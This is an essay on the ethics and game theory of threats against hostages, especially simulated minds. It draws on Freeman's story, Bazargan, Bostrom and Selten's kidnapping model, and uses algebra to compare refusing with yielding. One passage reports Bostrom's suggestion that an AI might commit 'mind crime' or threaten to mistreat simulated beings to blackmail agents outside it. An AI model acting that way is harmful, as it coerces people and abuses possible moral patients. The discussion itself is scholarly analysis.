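# The moral cost of ignoring harm to hostages in order to deter threats

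## How threats against third parties work, and what it means to ignore them

Someone who makes a threat against a third party demands that the listener comply or somebody else will be harmed, and relies on the listener's concern for the victim. Kidnappers and hijackers make such threats to families and governments. Writers on ethics have also considered threats against animals and against minds that a threatener might create for the purpose. Ignoring these threats may discourage them, but it is morally difficult because the victims of any threats made anyway still suffer.

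Tim Freeman's short story *The Aliens have Landed!*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the problem to an extreme. Some people once copied their brain states into a computer and put them on the internet. Aliens picked up the data and made a trillion copies, whom they now torture in simulations running on 2,376 small black spheres. They will continue until humanity sends all ten billion of its members to death camps. For every sphere that humans destroy, the aliens promise to build two more in the outer Solar System, out of reach. Fred, General Thud's assistant, notes that there are a hundred copies for each living citizen. He thinks torture is much worse than death, so he concludes that total utility (the sum of everyone's welfare) is greater if humanity surrenders. Thud fires him and goes back to bed.

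Most readers will probably side with Thud about the surrender. His going back to sleep, and any reasoning behind it, are harder to judge.

### Threatener, target and hostage

The aliens are the *threatener*. Humanity, with Thud deciding on its behalf, is the *target*, the agent whose conduct the threatener wants to change. The trillion copies are the *hostages*. A hostage is a *moral patient* (a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake) whom the threatener harms or threatens to harm to influence someone who cares about it. Fred assumes that simulated people are moral patients, which a philosopher might dispute. The march into the camps is the *demand*. If the target refuses and the threatener then inflicts the harm, the result is an *executed threat*. In Freeman's story the torture has already begun when the ultimatum arrives. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when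 extortion is feasible, lists this tactic of carrying out part of a threat among the ways to show commitment to the rest.

The same parts appear in international law. Article 1 of the United Nations' *International Convention against the Taking of Hostages* (1979) defines hostage-taking as seizing or detaining a person and threatening to kill, injure or continue to detain them, in order to compel someone else to act or refrain from acting as a condition of release. The treaty uses "third party" for the state, organisation or individual being pressured, while philosophers mostly use it for the hostage.

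Refusing a threat is attractive because carrying it out usually leaves the threatener worse off. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first delivered in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) modeled blackmail as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Since punishing also hurts the threatener, the threat is hard to believe, and the threatener must find a way to make it credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which one player can press a button that destroys another's $10,000, at a cost of $500 to the one who presses it, and demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. A threatener who foresees a refusal has no reason to make the threat, while a target who pays gives others a reason to try. However, the threatener may first commit itself, visibly and irrevocably, to carrying out the threat, so that a target who foresees this gives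 in. According to the essay, there is no obvious solution even for two agents who can simulate each other perfectly.

Now suppose that the button hurts a stranger instead of emptying the target's account. A target who refuses keeps the $1,000 and loses nothing, apart from any grief over the stranger's suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes the most ordinary cases as having two parties, a coercer and a coercee. A hostage is a third party, who has no decision to make. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) distinguishes the cases by who is harmed. In ordinary coercion the target chooses between harms to its own interests, and in moral coercion between harms to innocent third parties. Someone who defies a mugger risks their own body, which most people would regard as theirs to risk, while someone who defies a kidnapper risks another person's. The refuser may also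 benefit, since a reputation for refusing discourages later demands, but the present hostage suffers to establish that reputation. Future hostages also benefit if the reputation works, and much of the case for refusal rests on them.

A *taken hostage* existed before the threat, while a *created hostage* is one whom the threatener brings into existence in order to make the threat. The treaty's language of seizing and detaining fits taken hostages. Kidnappers have to find their hostages among existing people, whose families and governments may fight for them. Freeman's aliens create theirs by copying a file, so only the aliens' computing power limits the number of hostages. If nobody made the threat, a taken hostage would still exist, but a created hostage would not.

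| Course of events | Target | Taken hostage | Created hostage | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the threat | Keeps everything | Lives as before | Never exists | Gains nothing |
| Target complies | Meets the demand | Goes free, if the threatener keeps its word | Suffers no further, if the threatener keeps its word | Gets what it wanted |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | Keeps everything | Goes free | Suffers no further | Loses credibility |
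| Target refuses, threatener executes | Keeps everything, may grieve | Suffers | Suffers | Bears the cost of execution |

Successful deterrence lets people who would have been taken hostage carry on with their lives. When the threat is to create hostages and harm them, deterrence prevents a great deal of misery, but the hostages never exist and so can't be grateful for it.

### Three ways of ignoring a hostage

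A threatener has leverage because the target cares about something. Bazargan calls the tactic "hacking" someone's aims: the coercer arranges matters so that the target would achieve its goals better if it did not have them. The example is a blackmailed adulterer. If he did not care about keeping the affair private, the blackmailer would have no leverage, and the affair would more likely stay private. Fred's concern for simulated people has the same structure, since the aliens would have had no reason to torture the copies if they had believed that nobody on Earth cared about them. But the two cases differ in a way that weakens the argument that Fred should, for the copies' own sake, stop caring. If the adulterer stopped minding exposure, it would no longer be bad for him, whereas any copy that the aliens tortured anyway would suffer just as much if Fred stopped minding.

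There are at least three things that ignoring a hostage could mean, and Thud is a different man under each.

He may hold a *refusal policy*, a standing commitment not to yield to threats, and still count the hostages' suffering as bad. This Thud agrees with Fred that the torture of a trillion people is a catastrophe. He refuses because he thinks yielding would bring more such ultimatums. But he would get out of bed and look for a way to stop the spheres that did not involve the camps. If he found none, he would think he owed the copies something, at least regret. Philosophers call this a *moral remainder*, which is what an agent still owes, or fittingly regrets, after a justified choice that left someone harmed.

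He may instead practise *discounting*, which is to count the suffering of hostages for less than equal suffering with another cause. Let *w* be the weight he gives it, between 0 and 1, let *s* be the badness of one copy's torture measured in deaths, and let *N* and *M* be the numbers of copies and citizens. A discounter who goes by the total surrenders when

*w* × *s* × *N* > *M*.

With a trillion copies and ten billion citizens, this comes to *w* × *s* > 1/100. If torture is ten times as bad as death, to pick a figure, Thud stays in bed only if he gives the copies less than a thousandth of the normal weight. The aliens can then make ten trillion copies, and the threshold drops to one ten-thousandth. Against taken hostages, whose number is limited, a discount may be enough to make threats unprofitable. Against created ones, any weight above zero leaves some number of hostages that would move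 him, and the threatener only has to be able to afford it. (The refusal policy avoids this because it does not run the sum afresh for each threat, provided it has no exception for very large ones.)

The remaining reading, *disregard*, sets *w* to zero, giving no weight to suffering that someone produces solely as leverage. On this reading, no number of copies would move Thud, and he has no reason to lie awake. Disregard is narrower than plain indifference, since a person who disregards leverage would still object if a sadist tortured the same copies for pleasure. Freeman leaves open whether Thud would object. When Fred's analyst, Michael, later asks whether Thud has nightmares about the simulations, Fred answers that Thud doesn't seem to care. That answer fits disregard, but it also fits a man who never thought that simulated people mattered.

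Fred's own position is the more interesting one morally. He has the nightmares. Michael points out that Fred did not care about simulations as a teenager, that his values changed once and could change again, and hands him a list of steps for changing them. Fred protests that he does not want to, though he would also prefer the aliens not to be able to jerk him around. Thud's indifference, whatever its scope, is simply how he is. Fred would be removing a concern that he now thinks correct, because having it is strategically expensive. (A milder alteration is the *surrogate goal*, a harmless thing that an agent comes to care about so that threateners aim at it instead of at what matters.)

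### What the target gives up by complying

Consequentialists and deontologists judge these choices differently. *Consequentialism* is the view that rightness depends only on how good the results are, so a consequentialist compares the suffering a refusal allows now with the suffering it prevents later. *Deontology* is the view that duties, rights and constraints also determine what is right, whatever the total result. Deontologists commonly hold that committing a harm is worse than allowing one, and that intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it.

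In Freeman's story, a deontologist can defend Thud's refusal without appealing to deterrence, by distinguishing between committing harm and allowing it. Surrender would require Thud to send ten billion people to their deaths, whereas refusal requires only that he fail to stop what the aliens are doing. The story therefore makes refusal look easier to defend than it usually is. Bazargan uses the term "partial" moral coercion for cases in which one of the two options wrongs no third party, such as when a villain will kill an innocent person unless the target hands over a thousand dollars. Since paying wrongs nobody, a target who could pay but refuses needs some other defence, and the obvious one is that payment would encourage more threats.

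*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes a case closer to ransom. Part of the essay examines whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future by bargaining. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can therefore threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he does not value at all. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. The animals are taken hostages if she already has them and created hostages if she breeds them for the purpose.

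Whether Alice is making a threat depends largely on what she would have done without Bob. If she already ran a harsh farm for profit and he paid her to close it, that would be a trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the distinction using a "default option", roughly what each side would do if it were simply pursuing its own ends, and concedes that the notion is vague. Disregard is vague for the same reason. To give no weight to suffering produced solely as leverage, Bob has to be able to tell which suffering that is, and a farmer who has once taken money to stop may run a harsher farm the next year both for profit and as leverage.

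Moorhouse and MacAskill worry first about threats that are carried out. Suppose that 1 per cent of all resources goes into carrying them out. If bad things weigh no more than good things, *Convergence and Compromise* puts the loss at no more than 2 percentage points of the value of the future: one point of good that the resources could have produced, and one point of bad that they produce instead. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the 99 points of good that remain are outweighed by 100 points of bad, and the future is worse than an empty one. Threats to cause harm also tend to give the threatener more leverage than threats to withhold benefits, for the same resources spent. Threateners could also use Fred's remedy. MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that some groups could modify themselves, or bind themselves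 by commitments, to produce what others regard as bad unless those others pay.

Their other worry applies even if no threat is ever carried out. People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten anyone, so they would pay without ever collecting, and could lose most of what they own. If Bob always pays, Alice's animals are safe, but he can no longer spend that money on other animals or on anything else he rightly values. Paying therefore has victims too, though they are harder to identify than the animals in front of Alice. It is unclear how likely any of this is. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no probability, and they acknowledge that they have not looked into threats in much depth and that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because people fear that spreading such research makes threats more likely.

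The first moral question is whether a target may let hostages suffer so that threateners make fewer threats. The second is whether it may stop caring about the hostages for the same reason. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second. For example, Bob might refuse Alice on principle but still grieve for the animals and try to get them away from her. Answering yes to either question for the sake of deterrence assumes that ignoring hostages makes threats rarer, which is an empirical question.

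## Establishing who the hostages are and how much they suffer

Even when a refusal policy discourages most threats, hostages bear the harm if a threatener carries one out. The amount of harm depends on whether the hostages exist, whether they can feel anything, how many there are and how badly they suffer. A target who ignores harm to hostages doesn't need to estimate any of this. Ignoring it may help deter threats, but it would do so whether or not the hostages suffered.

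### Whether a motive can make suffering less bad

Suppose the aliens torture two copies of the same man in the same way for an hour, one to extort humanity and the other because an alien enjoys watching. Neither copy knows the reason. Their pain, their fear and their wish for it to stop are the same at every moment, yet under disregard, only the second copy's suffering counts. A hostage who learns the reason may feel humiliated, or hopeful that someone will meet the demands, and this could make the hour worse or better for him. Those additional feelings belong in an estimate of how much he suffers, but they don't justify leaving his suffering out.

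In his argument to Fred, Michael offers a way around this. Fred never chose to care about simulations, and he concedes that the value one assigns to them seems arbitrary. If it is, he has little reason to keep a concern that gives the aliens influence over him.

People also learn arithmetic growing up without choosing to, and nobody thinks this makes arithmetic revisable. If there are facts about what matters, the teenage Fred, who by his own account cared about nobody else, may have been wrong. If there are no such facts, his concern for the ten billion living citizens is as arbitrary as his concern for the copies, and Michael's argument gives him no more reason to drop one than the other. Fred would also have to judge the procedure by the values he has now, and by those values a trillion people would still be in torment after he completed it.

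Ceasing to care would solve the blackmailed adulterer's problem, but it would not help the copies. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, notes that kicking over a pyramid of pebbles may wrong the person who stacked it but does not wrong the pyramid, whereas kicking a dog wrongs the dog, even if its owner permits it. Harming the copies likewise wrongs the copies themselves.

A better argument for disregarding hostages' suffering starts from the idea that a thing's origins often affect its value. A perfect forgery is worth less than the original painting, although nobody can see the difference. Many people also find a murderer's misery in prison less regrettable than the same misery in an innocent person, because of how it came about. If the origin of suffering can make it less bad in that case, perhaps it can also do so when the suffering results from extortion.

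The prison example depends on something the sufferer did, but a hostage has done nothing, so the relevant history is the threatener's. When people let an injurer's motive affect their judgement, they usually think a deliberate injury is worse than the same injury from a falling branch, so a history of extortion should make the harm worse. Disregard requires that history to reduce the badness to zero, and to do so only when the harm is used as leverage. The obvious reason to want such a rule is that caring attracts threats. That is a reason to act as if the suffering weighed less, and perhaps to wish that one did not care, but it is not evidence that the suffering is less bad.

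Someone might instead discount the suffering of created hostages because of how they came to exist. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative proposals, includes a principle against this, which holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman mention possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status above what its own capacities would support, as with pets and babies. Shelly Kagan gives a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the human came so close to having typical ones. Both exceptions raise a being's status, so neither would put a copy of a human mind below the level that its own capacities support.

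One proposal on the same list has a similar purpose to disregard. The law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to produce them. Such a rule takes away what the producer wanted, and a copy can lose its vote without being in pain. Discounting the copy's pain instead would not stop the pain.

The fact that a created hostage would otherwise never have existed does little to lower the moral cost of ignoring its suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe a family of views on which helping existing people matters more than creating new happy ones. On these views, never existing is no misfortune, but it is still bad to exist and be badly off.

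### Simulated people and mind crime

Whether the hostages can suffer is a serious question if they are simulations, though nobody would ask it if the aliens had grown them from human DNA. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating simulated beings, quotes an argument that simulations might suffer. Neuroscientists generally accept that consciousness is a property or product of the brain. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so equations can represent their activity to any level of precision. A computer could solve those equations to simulate a brain just as precisely, and the simulation might be conscious.

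The argument establishes only a possibility. A computer can simulate digestion without digesting any food, but a computer that perfectly simulates someone adding numbers does add them. Much of the disagreement is over whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like addition. Bostrom and Shulman think it is more like addition. They say that the right computational structure is enough for consciousness, and that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They reject the views of John Searle and Ned Block, among others. Freeman's copies are a favourable case for their position because each copy reproduces a particular human brain. A separate argument would be needed to show that programs with a different design are conscious.

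In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. His main example is an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them once it has nothing more to learn from them. He compares this to what scientists do with lab rats, and says the result might be equivalent to genocide. He discusses hostages in a single sentence (p. 126), which says that such an AI might threaten to mistreat sentient simulations, or commit to rewarding them, in order to blackmail or incentivise agents outside it. Sotala and Gloor also include blackmail under mind crime. Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025), discussed on the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped, applies the term more widely to the potential abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital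 minds.

The simulations in Bostrom's main example suffer as a by-product of research, and the AI has no reason to let anyone know. A blackmailer, by contrast, has to show the target some evidence of suffering, and so has a motive to fake it. Bostrom and Shulman point out, in discussing entertainment, that a contented digital actor could play a character in pain, and that a system with no consciousness might mimic suffering. A video like the one the aliens send Fred could therefore show a real victim, a contented actor or a system that feels nothing.

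A threatener could also create hostages by accident. Yudkowsky argues in *Nonperson Predicates* that the most accurate predictive model of a person may be detailed enough to be a person. A threatener might therefore create someone before making any threat, by modelling a target closely enough to find out whether it would refuse.

### What experts estimate

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, specialists in AI research and policy, philosophers and other academics, and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median participant gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle.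 The median probability that they will be created was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience, but expected machine-learning systems to come first. Caviola and Saad recruited participants partly through digital-minds research groups, and warn that the sample probably over-represents people who take the possibility of digital minds seriously.

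*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers, along with members of the US public. Among researchers asked to give probabilities for fixed dates, rather than dates for fixed probabilities, the median probability that an AI system with subjective experience already existed in 2024 was 1 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. The mean for 2024 was about 12 per cent, which indicates that a minority gave much higher figures.

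Most of these figures concern when somebody will build the first digital mind, and none is the probability that a particular group of hostages is sentient. A threatener with working brain emulations may already have built a digital mind. The 90 per cent figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the probability that those emulations are sentient, because digital minds could be possible even if these emulations feel nothing. If the threat is to mistreat an ordinary chatbot, a probability nearer to 1 per cent might be appropriate, although that figure describes the systems of 2024.

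### An expected-harm estimate

An expected-harm estimate multiplies four things:

*expected harm = P(the hostages exist) × P(they are sentient, if they exist) × number × intensity*

Intensity here means the number of years of torture that each hostage undergoes, as a human would experience them. Suppose a threatener claims to hold a million simulated people and threatens to torture each for one year. The target thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they exist and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance that they are sentient. The expected harm is then 50,000 years of torture. The table changes one factor at a time, using invented figures.

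| Change from the first case | P(exist) | P(sentient) | Number | Intensity | Expected years of torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 million | 1 | 50,000 |
| Target confirms that they exist | 1 | 0.5 | 1 million | 1 | 500,000 |
| Hostages are chatbots | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| Threatener claims a billion, and the target is no more sceptical | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 billion | 1 | 50 million |
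| Simulations run a hundred times faster | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 million | 100 | 5 million |
| All are identical copies, and these count as one | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The two probabilities can't exceed 1, so confirming that the hostages exist multiplies the estimate by ten at most. The number of hostages and the intensity of their suffering are limited only by the threatener's computing power. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that digital minds could multiply very rapidly, and that a single digital mind might experience many lifetimes in a few hours. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the same computation produces the same experience whether it takes a minute or an hour, so running the simulation faster adds suffering only if the threatener uses the extra speed to run more of it.

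If the million hostages run on the same kind of program, probably all of them are sentient or none are. The figure of 50,000 expected years of torture would then represent a 5 per cent chance of a million years and a 95 per cent chance of none, rather than 50,000 certain victims. Someone who maximises expected value treats this the same as a certain 50,000 years, but someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes will find it more alarming. The estimate also assumes that the threatener carries out the threat, so the target needs a further estimate of deterrence to decide whether to refuse.

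### Whether identical copies multiply suffering

The last row of the table depends on a dispute about copies. Bostrom and Shulman claim that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program result in "twice as much" conscious experience as one. The opposing view is that two runs identical in every detail produce a single experience that occurs in two places. On this view, running an hour of agony a second time adds no more agony, just as reprinting a novel adds no new story.

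If the universe is large enough, an exact duplicate of almost any experience probably exists somewhere. The single-experience view then implies that torturing someone here doesn't change how much suffering there is, which is hard to believe. The opposing view has trouble with a computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors. If two runs contain two sufferers, it is unclear why this computer does not, or how far apart its circuits must be before it does. Bostrom and Shulman restrict their claim to "independent implementations", but this leaves open what makes two implementations independent. Still, the single-experience view's implication about torture seems more damaging than this problem.

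Counting identical copies as one helps the target of a threat less than the table suggests. Freeman's aliens made a trillion copies of a few people, and if identical copies count as one, humanity faces the torture of only those few. But the copies stop being identical once they have different experiences, and the aliens could ensure that with a little random noise. The single-experience view would then have to hold that nearly identical experiences also count for little more than one. That is harder to defend, since two people's toothaches are separate experiences even when they are very similar.

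### Pascal's mugging

A threatener can also increase the expected harm just by claiming a larger number of hostages. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability the victim assigns to the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make the expected harm outweigh the loss of five dollars. The stranger does not need to create any hostages, and a victim who gives in to this reasoning can expect similar threats from other people.

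One reply is that a claim should become less believable as the number of hostages grows. If a target gives a 10 per cent probability to a million hostages, its probability for a trillion would have to fall to one in ten million to keep the expected harm the same. Some fall is reasonable, because a trillion simulations need far more computing power than a million, and very few people can ever be in a position where the fate of a trillion others depends on them. But evidence can overcome a probability that low, so the reply works best against the stranger who offers none. Fred's side had analysed the spheres and the aliens' engineering diagrams, and if that analysis was sound, the reply would not help Thud.

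Another reply puts a ceiling on how bad an outcome can be. This stops the mugger, but it also means that once enough people are suffering, torturing another billion makes the outcome hardly any worse. A target could instead ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a trillion, but a large risk can consist of many small ones that each fall below it. Paying might also cause the catastrophe, just as refusing might, and if the mugger has given no evidence either way, the two possibilities may roughly cancel. They no longer cancel once the mugger has shown some ability to carry out the threat.

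The ceiling and the threshold both change how the target weighs disasters that nobody is threatening, which is a serious drawback in a response to extortion. A refusal policy is narrower and lets the target keep ordinary views about large numbers and small probabilities, but it needs its own justification.

### Doubting the hostages because it is convenient

Perhaps few such threats would be made, because few of the people worth threatening would be swayed by harm to simulated hostages. A president would probably ignore a threat to make an enormous number of simulated beings suffer, and an extortioner who foresees this will threaten voters or the president's family instead. Similarly, anyone who wanted to influence vegans could already threaten to mistreat animals, but vegans are a scattered group and extortioners would gain little from coercing them.

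This is a good reason to expect few threats of this kind at present, but it may not last. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one, and thought moderate support for protecting them from basic harms might emerge in the same period. The target also doesn't have to be a president. Moorhouse and MacAskill's Bob only has to care about the victims and control something that Alice wants, and the agents in Bostrom's remark about blackmail don't have to be human. If someone does make the threat, the indifference of most other people doesn't help the hostages.

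Doubting that the hostages are sentient can have the same effect as discounting their suffering. Thud would stay in bed if he gave the copies a weight below one thousandth, or if he gave them full weight but a probability of sentience below one in a thousand. One in a thousand is a tenth of the probability that the median AI researcher gave in 2024 for the existence of any sentient AI system, and Thud would have to go below it for accurate copies of human brains. A probability should follow the evidence, whereas a discount is a decision about what to count, so a target who lowers the probability because the demand is burdensome is discounting without admitting it.

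A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, argues against dismissing simulated people. If there are 63 billion simulated humans and 7 billion apparently real ones, each should think it 90 per cent likely that they are simulated, so someone who considers simulated people morally unworthy is probably judging themselves. The argument assumes that simulated people have feelings, which a sceptic denies. If simulations feel nothing, anyone who feels something can conclude that they are not one.

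Uncertainty itself supports more caution than that sceptic may want. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the fumigant when one of them hears what might be knocking. The other asks whether it could have been the wind and, when his colleague isn't certain, tells him to start fumigating. Checking would take only a few minutes. A target who faces a ruinous demand may have much better reasons to refuse, but those reasons don't make it any less likely that the hostages exist. Targets can check whether the demand has swayed their judgement by asking what they believed before they heard it. Thud, for example, watches the video and agrees that it shows torture before Fred has told him what the aliens want.

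## Calculating whether refusal prevents more suffering than it allows

To choose between a policy of refusing and a policy of yielding, a target needs to know how much the hostages of one threat would suffer, how many threats each policy attracts, and how often threateners carry them out. These inputs are mostly guesses, but simple algebra can combine them to show how much refusing must deter threats before it prevents more suffering than it allows.

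### Comparing a refuser with a yielder

The calculation compares two targets who are alike except that threateners know one always refuses and the other always yields. In a given year, the refuser faces a threat with probability *qR* and the yielder with probability *qY*. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability *e*, which causes the hostages harm *H*. Yielding causes a loss *C*, which includes the demand itself and any later harm it funds, measured in the same units as *H*. A share *r* of *H* occurs even if the target yields, because captivity is harmful and some threateners break their word.

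Each threat costs the refuser's side *eH* on average and the yielder's side *C* + *rH*. Over the year, the expected losses are

refuser: *qR* × *eH*

yielder: *qY* × (*C* + *rH*)

Refusal is better when the first is smaller, which means that

*qR*/*qY* < (*C* + *rH*)/(*eH*).

The left-hand side is the fraction of threats that refusal fails to prevent, and the right-hand side is the largest fraction that a refuser can tolerate.

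Suppose that an executed threat does 1,000 units of harm, the target loses 50 by yielding, threateners execute four out of five refused threats, and hostages suffer nothing once the target yields. Each refused threat then results in an average loss of 800, so the limit is 50/800, or 0.0625. Yielding to a hundred threats results in a loss of 5,000, the same as refusing 6.25 threats. Refusal therefore has to prevent more than 93.75 per cent of threats to cause less suffering than yielding. Even if it prevented nine threats out of ten, it would leave more suffering.

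The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If a tenth of the harm happens even after yielding, the loss from yielding to each threat rises from 50 to 150, and refusal has to prevent only 81.25 per cent of threats. If instead the demand rises to 600, refusal has to prevent only a quarter of them.

| Case (*H* = 1,000) | *C* | *r* | *e* | Limit on *qR*/*qY* | Refusal must prevent more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
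| Small demand | 50 | 0 | 0.8 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| A tenth of the harm happens anyway | 50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 18.75% | 81.25% |
| Large demand | 600 | 0 | 0.8 | 75% | 25% |
| Large demand, and a tenth happens anyway | 600 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Small demand, threatener usually bluffs | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

When the limit is above 100 per cent, refusing is better even if it deters nobody. This happens in the small-demand case if threateners carry out fewer than one in twenty of the threats that are refused, and more generally whenever yielding causes more suffering than it spares the hostages.

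*C* is easy to miscount. A target gives up far more of moral importance by paying if the money would have bought malaria nets than if it would have bought a yacht. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that meeting a $10,000 demand may cost far more than $10,000, because it invites further threats. *qY* already includes further threats against the same target, so adding them to *C* would count them twice. Threats against other people, perhaps made because kidnappers conclude that families in that city pay, do belong in *C*.

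The value of *e* may also depend on the policy. According to the book chapter *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may have unintended effects on the number of deaths. If refusal raised *e* from 0.8 to 1, it would have to prevent more than 95 per cent of threats in the small-demand case. The inequality also ignores any suffering of hostages whose threatener eventually backs down, but this matters less. If they also undergo a tenth of the harm, the limit in the second row falls only from 18.75 to about 18.3 per cent.

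The comparison counts each unit of suffering equally, however the suffering is distributed. Carrying out the threat inflicts a thousand units on a few hostages, whereas yielding may harm many people slightly. Counting the hostages' severe suffering double would halve the first limit, to about 3 per cent.

### Why larger threats may come with larger demands

A threatener who asks for 50 when the harm is 1,000 seems to be asking for too little. A target who judged each threat separately would pay up to 800 to avoid an expected harm of 800, so a threatener who knew this would ask for more.

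How much more is one of the questions that Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, tried to answer. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate his game and extend it. The kidnapper names a demand and the family makes an offer. There is then some chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage even though he gains nothing by it. This chance is *a* if the family offers nothing, and it falls steadily to zero as the offer approaches the demand. The kidnapper does best with the largest demand that the family will meet in full, which is

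*a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*),

where *W* is the family's loss if the hostage dies and *q* is the probability that the police catch the kidnapper and return the ransom. The demand is proportional to *W*, so a family that has twice as much to lose faces a demand twice as large.

If *a* is 0.8, *W* is 1,000 and *q* is 0.1, the kidnapper's best demand is about 494. The family expects to lose about 444 if it pays, because it may get the money back, and 800 if it offers nothing. The limit on *qR*/*qY* is therefore 444/800, or about 56 per cent, so refusal has to prevent about 44 per cent of kidnappings. With no harm after payment, the limit in Selten's model is always 1/(1 + *a*). Since *a* is below 1, refusal never has to prevent more than half of the kidnappings by someone who demands as much as he profitably can.

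This is a much easier standard to meet than 93.75 per cent, but it depends on the target caring enough about the hostage. *W* is the family's loss, while *H* is the harm to the hostage. If a government cares about a foreign hostage only a tenth as much as it should, its *W* is 100 and the expected cost of meeting the demand is about 44. Since *H* is still 1,000, refusal would have to prevent about 94 per cent of kidnappings. A small demand may therefore reflect how little the target cares, which also makes it easy for the target to refuse.

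Demands also can't exceed what the target has. Suppose a target can pay at most 600, and the threatener raises the harm from a thousand to a million by creating more hostages. If hostages suffer nothing after the target yields, the limit falls from 75 per cent to 0.075 per cent, so a refuser would have to prevent more than 999 threats in every thousand. If a tenth of the harm happens even after the target yields, the limit falls no lower than *r*/*e*, or 12.5 per cent, because yielding still leaves a hundred thousand units of harm.

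### When a threat pays

Whether refusal can prevent that many threats depends on what threateners expect to gain. Let *p* be the probability that the target yields, *G* the threatener's gain if it does, and *k* the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat if it doesn't. *Credible commitments* notes that a threat is costly to its maker when it fails, while a promise is costly when it succeeds. The threatener therefore loses *k* only in the cases where the target refuses. If it always executes in those cases, it expects to gain

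*pG* − (1 − *p*)*k*.

The threatener's expected gain is zero or less when *p*, the probability that the target yields, is at most *k*/(*G* + *k*), where *G* is the gain if the target yields and *k* is the loss from carrying out the threat. If *G* is 100 and *k* is 5, the threat is unprofitable when the target yields at most about 4.8 per cent of the time. A target who yields to one threat in ten is worth threatening, since the threatener gains an average of 10 per threat when the target's yielding is counted and loses only 4.5 from carrying out threats.

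Many real threateners have costs whether or not the target yields. A kidnapper has to seize someone, hide them and feed them. If this costs 20, the threat is unprofitable unless the target yields more than about 24 per cent of the time. Someone who creates hostages by copying a file has almost no such costs.

Punishment can deter kidnapping even if the family always pays. In Selten's game, the kidnapper stays at home if the expected ransom is less than the expected punishment. With the figures above, he expects about 444 from the ransom and has a one-in-ten chance of capture, so a punishment that he regarded as worse than losing 4,444 would deter him. Iqbal and colleagues explain that more policing also raises the ransom demand, because a family that expects to recover the ransom is willing to pay more. They also find that releasing the hostage may no longer be the kidnapper's best choice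 if the police are more likely to catch kidnappers who release their hostages than those who kill them.

### Three conditions for profitable extortion

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives three rules of thumb for when extortion works well and applies them to the earlier example of a $500 button that destroys $10,000 unless the other player pays $1,000.

| Ratio | Extortion works well if | In the button example |
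|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain from payment, divided by its loss from execution | above 1 | 1,000/500 = 2 |
| Target's loss from paying, divided by the further loss if the threatener executes instead | below 1 | 1,000/9,000 = 0.11 |
| Target's loss from execution, divided by the threatener's loss | above 1 | 10,000/500 = 20 |

The essay suggests that all three conditions have to hold. If pressing the button cost $5,000, the first ratio would be 0.2 and the threat would look much less plausible. If the demand were $9,000, the second would be 9, and the target might as well refuse and risk the threat being carried out. If pressing the button destroyed all of the threatener's money too, the third would be 1 and the threat would be hard to believe. Cold war nuclear powers could do each other enormous harm, but demanding money under threat of a nuclear attack would have made little sense because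 the other side could retaliate.

These are rules of thumb that the essay doesn't prove, but the first follows closely from the calculation above. The highest probability of yielding at which a threat isn't profitable is 1/(1 + *G*/*k*), which is a third for the $500 button and about 83 per cent for the $5,000 button.

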